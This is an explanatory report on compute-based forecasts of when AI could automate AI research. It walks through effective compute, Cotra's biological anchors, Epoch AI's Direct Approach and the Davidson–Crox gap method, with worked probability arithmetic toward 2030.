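# The Compute Needed to Automate AI Research, and the Probability of Reaching It by 2030

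## How a compute forecast becomes a probability

To forecast from compute when AI will gain a given ability, a forecaster estimates how much computation it takes to train a model with that ability and how much computation developers will have by a given date. The forecast is the probability that developers will have enough by then. In this report, the ability is doing all or nearly all the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI.

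By about 2000, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had each predicted when human-level AI would arrive based on how many operations per second a human brain performs, according to the short history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and most of the forecasts below build on or resemble hers.

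### Training compute and its units

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs batches of examples through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the output. This is all arithmetic, and a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. In a summary by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros).

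The forecast is based on compute rather than something closer to intelligence partly because compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's guide to the 2020 report, Cotra also thought compute was the most likely bottleneck, since many of the designs behind modern AI had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to train them.

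An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP is three OOMs. Forecasters nearly always work in OOMs, or on a logarithmic scale, because compute grows by multiplication. The training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which is a steady 0.7 OOM a year. Ability also seems to track the logarithm of compute more closely than compute itself. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, assumes that each extra OOM of training compute adds the same number of points to a general capability score.

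The scale matters most when a forecaster is very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster believes only that the requirement lies somewhere between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Spreading probability evenly over the ordinary number line would put 90% of it between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶, a strong claim that the forecaster probably doesn't intend. Spreading it evenly over the exponents instead gives each of the six OOMs a one-in-six chance.

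### Effective compute and the reference year

Each year, developers train models with more compute and find better algorithms and data that let them reach the same ability with less compute. Forecasters combine both kinds of progress into one quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI defines in a newsletter on software progress as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method matches an older model with a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 10²⁸ FLOP with the old one.

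Effective compute has to be measured against a reference year, whose algorithms serve as the unit. Cotra used 2020, as did Davidson (2023) in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. In a forecasting model published in 2023, Epoch AI expressed the compute requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms.

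Compute requirements stated in different years' algorithms are easy to confuse because the figures look alike. A requirement of 10³³ FLOP in 2023 algorithms is harder to meet than one of 10³³ FLOP in 2020 algorithms, and how much harder depends on the rate of algorithmic progress between those years. Under Davidson's deliberately conservative assumption that efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the two requirements differ by a factor of about 2.3. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, they differ by a factor of a thousand.

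The requirement describes a hypothetical in which experts in 2020 receive the enormous quantity of compute, spend roughly two to five years experimenting with it and designing a training run, and then succeed, as Davidson explains. Nobody in 2020 could have trained an AI researcher just by adding compute to an existing training run. In this picture, later software progress only reduces the compute required.

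Effective compute is a large simplification. Forecasters usually assume that an efficiency gain is the same for small and huge training runs, which may be false. They also need a measure of ability, because "the same performance with less compute" has to mean performance on some task. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Effective compute is still the common unit of these forecasts, which are hard to compare without it.

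### The calculation

Three quantities go in.

- **R** is the requirement: the training compute that the chosen ability needs, using the algorithms of the reference year.
- **C** is the physical compute of the largest training run that anyone has carried out by the target date.
- **A** is the algorithmic gain between the reference year and the target date.

The probability of crossing the threshold by 2030 is then

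P(R ≤ C × A)

or, in exponents, the probability that log R is at most log C + log A. Since nobody knows R, the forecaster states a probability distribution over it, the requirement distribution. If C and A were certain, the answer would simply be the share of that distribution lying at or below C × A. Call that share the reachable probability.

In a toy case with 2025 as the reference year, a forecaster thinks R is equally likely to have any exponent from 27 to 37, so each of the ten OOMs has a 10% probability. The largest run by 2030 is 10²⁹ FLOP, and algorithms have improved a hundredfold since 2025, so effective compute is 10²⁹ × 10² = 10³¹ FLOP. Four of the ten OOMs lie below that, so the probability that R is reachable by 2030 is 40%. Without the algorithmic gain, it would be 20%.

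Now suppose the forecaster had taken the range from a report based on 2020 algorithms, but had still counted algorithmic progress only from 2025. If algorithms had improved a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025, effective compute in the report's units would be 10³³ and the correct probability would be 60%. The forecaster would still get 40%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

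In practice C and A are uncertain too. If the gain in the toy case is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, the reachable probability is either 30% or 50%, which again averages 40%. The average stays the same because the range is flat. When most of the probability is in the middle of the range, uncertainty about C and A can change the average as well as spread out the possible answers.

Real models do this averaging by simulation. The 2023 model from Epoch AI draws a value for each ingredient: the money developers spend on a training run, the FLOP a dollar buys, the algorithmic gain and the requirement. Multiplying the first two gives C. The program then checks whether effective compute exceeds the requirement in a given year, and repeats the process many times. The probability for that year is the percentage of draws in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

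The inputs can be correlated. Investment in AI buys chips and also pays researchers to find better algorithms, so if C is high, A is likely to be high too. Davidson's simulations assume a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different parts of AI. They also assume that investment grows faster when the requirement is low, on the reasoning that spending can grow more quickly from a small base. Both correlations make extreme outcomes more common than they would be if the inputs were drawn independently.

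### Which threshold R refers to

The same formula applies whatever milestone R is the requirement for, but forecasters disagree about which milestone to use. In a 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the idea of complete automation, because the automated share of research and development (R&D) approaches 100% without reaching it.

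| Source | Threshold | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Write code so well that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| METR | 99% automation | Perform 99% of AI R&D tasks, leaving people the rest |
| Planned Obsolescence | Full automation of AI R&D | Keep the leading company's technical progress within 25% of its old pace after the whole technical staff has gone |
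| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI R&D, with judgement about research equal to the best human's |
| Davidson | 100% automation | Replace people in every cognitive task, either in software and hardware R&D or in the whole economy |
| Cotra (2020) and Epoch AI | Transformative AI | Change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

The Automated Coder is probably the easiest of these, because coding is only part of research. Research also requires picking directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill the AI Futures Project models separately as "research taste". A forecast for the Automated Coder therefore covers only part of what automating research requires.

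Automating the last few percent of AI research can take much more compute. In Kwa's model, automation rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and Kwa gives a range for how steep the curve is. Across that range, the formula implies that going from 99% to 99.9% automation multiplies the required effective compute by between about 30 and about 16,000, or roughly one and a half to four OOMs.

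Davidson's headline figures cover the whole economy. They are for AI that could perform essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is Davidson's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI research is part of that work, so automating it cannot take more compute than automating all of it, and its requirement is somewhat lower in Davidson's model.

Transformative AI is harder to place relative to automated research. Davidson treats transformative AI as a lower bar than AGI and puts the two one OOM apart, but between transformative AI and automated research, neither is by definition a lower bar than the other. Epoch AI's 2023 model gives as its example of a transformative task producing scientific work that an expert cannot tell from a human's, and an AI that could do this might not be far from automating AI research. Anyone who expects automated research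 to lead to everything else within a year or two will also see little difference between the two targets. Automated research still looks like the easier one, but nobody has measured by how much.

Readers should check which event a published compute range is for before using it. The ranges from Cotra, Epoch AI's 2023 model and Davidson's headline estimate are for transformative AI or AGI. Using them unchanged for automated AI research would probably give too low a probability, because those events are probably harder to reach. In the toy case, lowering the whole range by one OOM would raise the probability from 40% to 50%.

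### Why 2030

Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by 625, or nearly three OOMs, before counting any improvement in algorithms. Each year at that pace brings a large additional share of the requirement distribution within reach.

Many analysts doubt that the pace can last into the 2030s, usually because of the money required. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share can't grow further, keeping up fourfold annual growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI investment every year, from a base near $1 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that funding will reach its limit in about 2029, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon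 Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) interprets OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending as implying slower growth from about 2028. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* concludes from these limits that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows significantly, though it admits this is a simplification. The date is less certain than this suggests. Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, still describes growth as appearing set to continue through 2030. Even if growth then slowed, compute would keep increasing, because chips keep improving and even flat spending adds to the stock of them. But each further year would add less to the probability. In the toy case, fivefold annual growth in hardware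 adds 7 percentage points a year to the reachable probability, while 1.25-fold growth, the rate to which compute growth eventually falls in Kwa's model, adds one.

This makes the exact deadline matter more than it would in a slower-moving field. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report tabulates the probability of transformative AI *before* 2030, while other forecasts use "by 2030", which may include some or all of that year. At the current pace, hardware alone adds 0.7 OOM in twelve months.

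## Requirement ranges derived from brains and from scaling laws

Cotra decided against estimating R, the compute requirement, by extrapolating from what AI can already do, because people disagree so widely about what to measure. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she recalled hearing both that AI was a thousand years away, because it had automated only 0.1% of jobs, and that it was a couple of years away, because it had solved vision, hearing and language and somebody only had to put them together.

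Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report uses the human brain to estimate how much computation intelligence needs. In 2023 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Direct Approach, which bases its estimate on the statistics of text. Both methods give very wide ranges for the compute that transformative AI requires.

### The biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts with an estimate of the brain's computing speed from Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and the central estimate counts a firing as one to ten FLOP, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In the interview with Filan, Cotra argued that hidden computation inside neurons matters only if each neuron does over a thousand times the work of a synapse, because the brain has about a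 thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. This was her response to the common intuition that the brain must do more computation than the estimate suggests.

An artificial system might need more or less compute than a brain. Human devices are often worse than their natural counterparts (a camera has fewer megapixels than an eye and takes more energy to make), so Cotra raised her estimate by a couple of orders of magnitude. But she thought a transformative model could do without some human abilities, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude. She settled on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

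Three of her six hypotheses assume that this model is a neural network much like those of 2020. Training it then takes

F × H × n

where F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and n is the number of data points. Larger networks need more data, and Cotra's reading of the evidence was that n grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she put the parameters at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly under the number of synapses in a brain.

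The horizon length, H, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is about a second for a language model predicting the next word, but might be ten minutes for a program playing a game of StarCraft, an hour for a student solving a hard problem and checking the answer in the textbook, and several years for an animal trying to reproduce. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three separate hypotheses for it: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). The geometric mean of the medium range is nearly nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, so her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 10¹⁴ data points.

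The other hypotheses use different biological quantities:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by three OOMs because AI models learn so much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read about 3,000 years' worth of text in training and was still less useful than a person at almost any language-based job.
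- **Genome.** The model runs at the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and learns over horizons of one to 32 years, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than through all possible brains.
- **Evolution.** Researchers have to redo the work of natural selection. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

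| Hypothesis | Median, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | Standard deviation of about 5 OOMs on the multiplier, longer tail upward | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 OOMs of horizon length, plus model size and data needs | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | Narrower than the three horizon hypotheses | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | As for short horizon | 30% |
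| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | As for short horizon | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Standard deviation of about 5 OOMs on the multiplier, longer tail downward | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | None | 10% |

Cotra set the weights from the top down. She thought it 90% likely that evolution's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon figure or less would be. She then divided the 80% by judgement. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected a year-long horizon to be the naive default and researchers to find ways to shorten it. She gave the lifetime hypothesis little weight because nobody had a plausible way to train large models as efficiently as children learn. She reduced the weight on the genome hypothesis because no successful network performs millions of operations per parameter at each step.

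The last 10% covers the possibility that all six hypotheses are too low. Cotra could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%, because machine learning had already made good progress on object recognition and motor control with a tiny fraction of the computation that natural selection used over hundreds of millions of years. For the date forecast, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all six hypotheses were too low.

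Cotra also removed all the probability below 10²³ FLOP and a steadily shrinking share of it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and if so little were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already. The change removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, moving its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others.

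### Why the range is so wide

The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told Filan. Most of that width comes from the spread within individual anchors, not from combining such different ones.

The anchors' medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOMs under Cotra's weights. The short-horizon distribution loses 10% of its probability to the cut at the low end, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 OOMs if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. If the other distributions are about as wide, the mixture has a standard deviation of 5.6 OOMs and its middle 95% covers 22 OOMs, which matches Cotra's figure. On this rough estimate, differences between the anchors account for a little over a third of the variance, and uncertainty within them accounts for the rest.

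Even a forecaster who was certain that the medium horizon anchor was right would still have a 95% range of about 18 OOMs. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about the size of the model, which affects training compute in two ways. A larger network takes more compute to run for each second of training, and it also needs more data because it has more parameters. Cotra estimates that making the model ten times larger multiplies training compute by about a hundred, so about two OOMs of uncertainty in the brain's compute become about four in the training requirement.

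The same arithmetic explains why the middle of the forecast is so stable. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the estimates. Cotra had found something similar when she gave all the anchors equal weight, but she conceded to Filan that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years. The weights, which she called "the most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, therefore matter most for near-term forecasts such as those for 2030.

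### What the extremes would require

The lifetime hypothesis would be right only if developers could build either a model that is much smaller than a brain and can be trained on feedback every few seconds, or a large model that learns about as efficiently as a child. Developers have since tested much of this range. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about five years after Cotra's reference year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses, that run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the lifetime median, and transformative AI has not arrived. At the tenfold yearly rate in Epoch AI's newsletter, the run would be equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which would also exceed the short-horizon median.

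At the other end, evolution's compute is relevant only if human methods of searching for an intelligent system are hardly better than natural selection, which seems very unlikely. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than the animal kingdom performs in a second. If the computation used in evolution were a good guide to ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures. She also thought that researchers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness.

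Cotra still left the median at 10⁴¹, which she described as an easy fudge to make up for things she might have undercounted, such as the chemistry inside very simple animals. Her count also leaves out the compute needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. She expected environments to take much less compute than the models in them, which is reasonable for a video game but less obviously so for an ecosystem. The result works better as a very generous upper bound than as an estimate of anything in particular.

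The long horizon is a more serious possibility and bears directly on research. Cotra thought an automated scientist would have to pick up unfamiliar ideas as quickly as a person does. Training methods of the time could not produce that ability directly, so developers might have to train a model to be good at learning. To compare how well two models learn, they might have to observe each for months, much as natural selection depended on how animals fared over their lifetimes.

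But there are many ways around this. A model can imitate experts or get approval for each step from people who understand the long-term aim. It can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning, or learn a skill on short tasks that carries over to long ones. Cotra tried a simple formula in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years when that share is 20% and 15 minutes when it is 80%. The requirement therefore differs by five OOMs between these two values, and nobody had measured the actual share.

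*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that later models have ruled out the short horizon, because they can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and are moving on to tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the time between a model's actions and its feedback in training. Language models get feedback on each word for most of their early training. If they can then do hours of work, training with short feedback has carried over to long tasks, and the short-horizon hypothesis looks more plausible than it did in 2020. The essay argues more convincingly that a horizon of years is probably too long, because few human projects need a single person to work for years without a break.

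### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's method estimates the compute needed to imitate people, rather than drawing on biology. The central assumption of *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) is that if even a skilled judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model is at least as competent at writing them. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

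To put a number on this, they use a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after one of the language models behind it:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with infinite N and D, because people's writing is never completely predictable.

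The gap L − E also measures how easily a perfect judge could tell that a machine wrote the model's text. Each token the model writes provides, on average, L − E units of evidence that a machine wrote it, measured in natural logarithms of the odds. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of nine to one, or 2.2 units. Because the judge sometimes stops at the wrong verdict, the average evidence at the stopping point is about 1.8 units. A perfect judge therefore needs about 1.8/(L − E) tokens on average.

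People are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs S times as many tokens as the perfect judge, where S is the slowdown factor. The number of tokens before the expert catches the model is then

k = 1.8 × S/(L − E)

A larger training run reduces L − E and so increases k, but only slowly. When developers split compute optimally between parameters and data, L − E scales as compute to the power −0.15. A model therefore needs about three million times as much compute (6.5 OOMs) to go undetected over ten times as much text.

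Epoch AI polled its own staff for the two main inputs. The 80% interval for k, the length over which a transformative model must pass as human, was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, guided by the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. The slowdown factor had a median of 53 and a 70% interval of 10 to 290. In its forecasting model, Epoch AI also treats the exponents a and b as uncertain, with central values of 0.34 and 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.05 each.

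In the middle of these intervals, k is about 21,000 tokens. A human expert with a slowdown of 53 would do as well with that much text as a perfect judge would with 400 tokens, so each token can provide at most 0.0044 units of evidence. According to the scaling law, training a model that meets this limit would take about 10³⁵ FLOP. Chinchilla was trained on about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and provides about 0.24 units per token, so the same expert should be able to identify its text after roughly 400 tokens.

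With the exponents fixed, the two polled intervals imply an 80% range of about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That is about 18 OOMs wide, compared with about 14 for Cotra's 80% range by the rough estimate above. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's method for its many free variables and its range of over 20 OOMs. Their own method has fewer inputs but is no more precise, because the scaling law multiplies any uncertainty about k or S by 6.5 on the log scale.

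Barnett and Besiroglu defend their range by arguing that experiments could narrow it. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time, stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and accuracy. Comparing their performance with the perfect judge's would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and see whether it predicts the compute that mastering those games took. Barnett and Besiroglu had run none of these tests when they published. Even an exact value for the slowdown factor would still leave an 80% range of about 13 OOMs, all of it from uncertainty about k.

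The bottom of the range assumes that passing as human for a few pages is enough, and that experts overlook nearly all the evidence in front of them. Under those assumptions, models could have been transformative at about Chinchilla's scale, but they weren't. The slowdown factor also weakens the argument, which relies on perfect imitation implying competence. A higher factor lowers the compute requirement by tolerating flaws that an inattentive reader would miss, possibly including subtle errors in a proof, and imitation with such flaws doesn't imply competence.

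The top of the range assumes that a model must pass as human to a nearly perfect judge over a book's worth of text, and that the scaling law holds some 20 orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit it. Even at the median of 10³⁵ FLOP, the scaling law implies training on about 4 × 10¹⁸ tokens of text, over ten million times what GPT-3 used. Nobody has a collection of human writing close to that size. A developer aiming at useful research would surely stop trying to reproduce every quirk of human prose long before this, so the figure is better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast.

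### Two corrections to the ceiling

Epoch AI made that adjustment in July 2023 by shrinking the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplying each exponent's distance from 25 by 5/7. A requirement of 10³⁵ became about 10³², and 10⁴⁴ became roughly 10³⁹. Epoch AI reasoned that the true requirement is probably no more than a few OOMs below the bound, provided that models trained to predict text remain the main approach to AI. The fraction 5/7 reflects that judgement and is not based on measurement. The adjustment also narrows the range by more than a quarter, though learning that a figure is an upper bound would not normally make anyone more certain of the true value.

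Epoch AI also adjusted its estimate for the absence of transformative AI as of early 2023, when the largest training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP. It treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate doubles with each order of magnitude of training compute, and defined the requirement as the scale at which one arrival a year would be expected. This avoids an abrupt cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make a requirement of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP impossible while leaving 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as likely as before.

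Under that assumption, each possible requirement loses more weight the more surprising it would make the lack of an arrival. Epoch AI counted eight years of runs at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. Before rescaling, a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps about a fifth of its weight, one of 10²⁶ just under half, and one of 10²⁸ more than four-fifths. Cotra's cut at the low end is cruder but has much the same effect. Both adjustments now understate the evidence against low requirements, because Grok 4 used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in Epoch AI's sequence, before counting algorithmic improvements.

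### Objections and later use

The most sweeping objection to the anchors came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could capture. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of this critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. This reply is partly fair, since Cotra offered the cost of training one large model as a proxy and said that cheaper routes might come first.

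In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. Epoch AI's guide to the report similarly treats the date it gives as a soft upper bound, because training one huge model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative AI. If the range gives upper bounds on the compute required, the share of the range within reach by 2030 is a lower bound on the probability of having enough compute by then.

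The complaint about testability is harder to answer. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the anchors predict only when AI reaches roughly human level, so nobody can check them against earlier milestones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that the weighted average landed close to the true requirement, perhaps by luck. Even that gives the anchors too much credit, because the true requirement is still unknown. Its evidence shows only that better figures for the growth of compute and algorithms bring the forecast into line with current opinion.

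Both ranges are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version of its Direct Approach model in March 2024 but left the code available. Cotra's framework has lasted longer because Davidson built his model on it, and in 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer growth figures. Cotra's original anchors model gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, while the original Direct Approach model gave 57% by 2030.

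## Requirement ranges derived from what AI already automates

Cotra chose not to extrapolate from existing AI because people disagreed so widely about how much it could do. They still disagree, but by late 2024 AI models were doing a small part of AI researchers' own work, which gave forecasters somewhere to start. The third method takes a recent model, estimates the share of research tasks it can do, and adds the effective compute that the remaining tasks seem to need:

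log R = log E + G

The compute requirement R is E × 10^G, where E is the model's effective compute and G is the remaining gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If a model with 10²⁷ effective FLOP is five OOMs short of doing all research, R is 10³² FLOP. This method avoids comparisons with brains, worms or human prose, but the share of research the model already automates and the remaining gap are both still largely guesses.

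### Davidson's gap

Davidson devised the gap to estimate how quickly AI would go from having a large economic effect to being able to do every cognitive task. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and counts AI as "readily" able to do a task if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so automating 1% of their work would be worth about $500 billion. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

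Davidson's best guess is that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes four more OOMs of effective compute, though anything from one to eight seems plausible. John Crox, who updated the model in 2025, reports that Davidson's central estimate for going from 1% to 20% is two OOMs, for a total of six from 1% to 100%.

The figure of four OOMs rests on several rough comparisons, which give different results. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and after using both models, Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five OOMs, might cross the gap. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with four OOMs less compute than others would require, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

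Evidence from human brain size suggests a smaller gap, of about two OOMs. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. Extrapolating this "heroically", as Davidson puts it, suggests that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. Making an AI model ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times the training compute. But this estimate treats ability as a single scale. An AI can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, so it might automate a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest.

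Davidson also argues that the gap would exceed five OOMs if AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from feedback every ten seconds but needed a month between actions and feedback to learn the rest. The gap could be smaller, though, because splitting a job between a person and a machine is often awkward. An AI that can take over a fifth of the world's work without much reorganisation may therefore already be close to taking over all of it.

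The gap also can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and the full requirement, so a forecaster can't choose the gap and the requirement independently. When Davidson discarded combinations in his simulations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

### From 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP

Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, based on Cotra's anchors. Crox replaced it with a figure based on models from late 2024.

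The calculation starts with effective compute. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, which gives roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Crox assumed that algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2022, which raised this to about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, keep their models' sizes secret, so Crox inferred them from the prices the companies charge. This gave about 10²⁷ for OpenAI's o1, which is the value Crox used, and half that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

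Crox then estimated that these models could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had found that leading models matched researchers working for about four hours on some research engineering problems, but such results don't translate directly into a share of the job. Willingness to pay provides another check on the estimate. A researcher earning $500,000 a year who would pay $500 a month for AI help values it at about 1% of the job.

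The last step is to calculate how much more compute it takes to go from 2.5% to 100%. If the two OOMs between 1% and 20% are spread evenly over the logarithm of the share, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOM past the 1% mark. That leaves 1.4 OOMs to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%, for a total of 5.4. Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10⁵·⁴ gives about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to Crox's published 2 × 10³².

This looks like a reduction of 3.7 OOMs from Davidson's figure, but the two figures may use different reference years. Davidson's report gives 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The interactive version of the model, as Crox quotes it, gives the same number with 2022 algorithms, and Crox measures effective compute from 2022. The 2020 date is more likely to be right, because Davidson took the distribution from Cotra, who used 2020.

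If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, 10³⁶ FLOP converts to about 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the real reduction in the estimate is about 3.5 orders of magnitude. If efficiency triples every year, the figures are about 10³⁵ FLOP and 2.7 orders of magnitude, and if it grows tenfold every year, they are about 10³⁴ FLOP and 1.7. At the fastest rate, more than half of the apparent reduction comes from measuring compute with 2022 algorithms instead of earlier ones.

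Crox also combined a share of AI research tasks with a gap that Davidson estimated for the whole economy. Davidson expects research to be somewhat easier to automate, so a model that can do 2.5% of AI research can probably do less than 2.5% of all cognitive work. Crox's estimate of 2 × 10³² FLOP for full economic automation is therefore too low. It is a better estimate for automating AI research, if the gap within research is about as wide as the gap across the economy.

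### How far each guess moves the answer

In the conservative variant, Crox assumes that late-2024 models could do 1% of research tasks and widens the full gap to eight OOMs, which gives 10³⁵ FLOP. In the aggressive variant, Crox assumes 10% and a gap of 4.5 OOMs. The table applies the same arithmetic to each combination, always starting from 10²⁷ effective FLOP and placing a third of the gap below the 20% mark, as in Davidson's central figures.

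| Share of research tasks in late 2024 | Gap of 4.5 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 2.5% | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 10% | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³² |

Raising the starting share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by one to two OOMs, while widening the gap from 4.5 to 8 OOMs raises it by about three. Uncertainty about the gap therefore matters more than uncertainty about the starting share. Nobody can measure the starting share precisely, and the size of the gap depends on impressions of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

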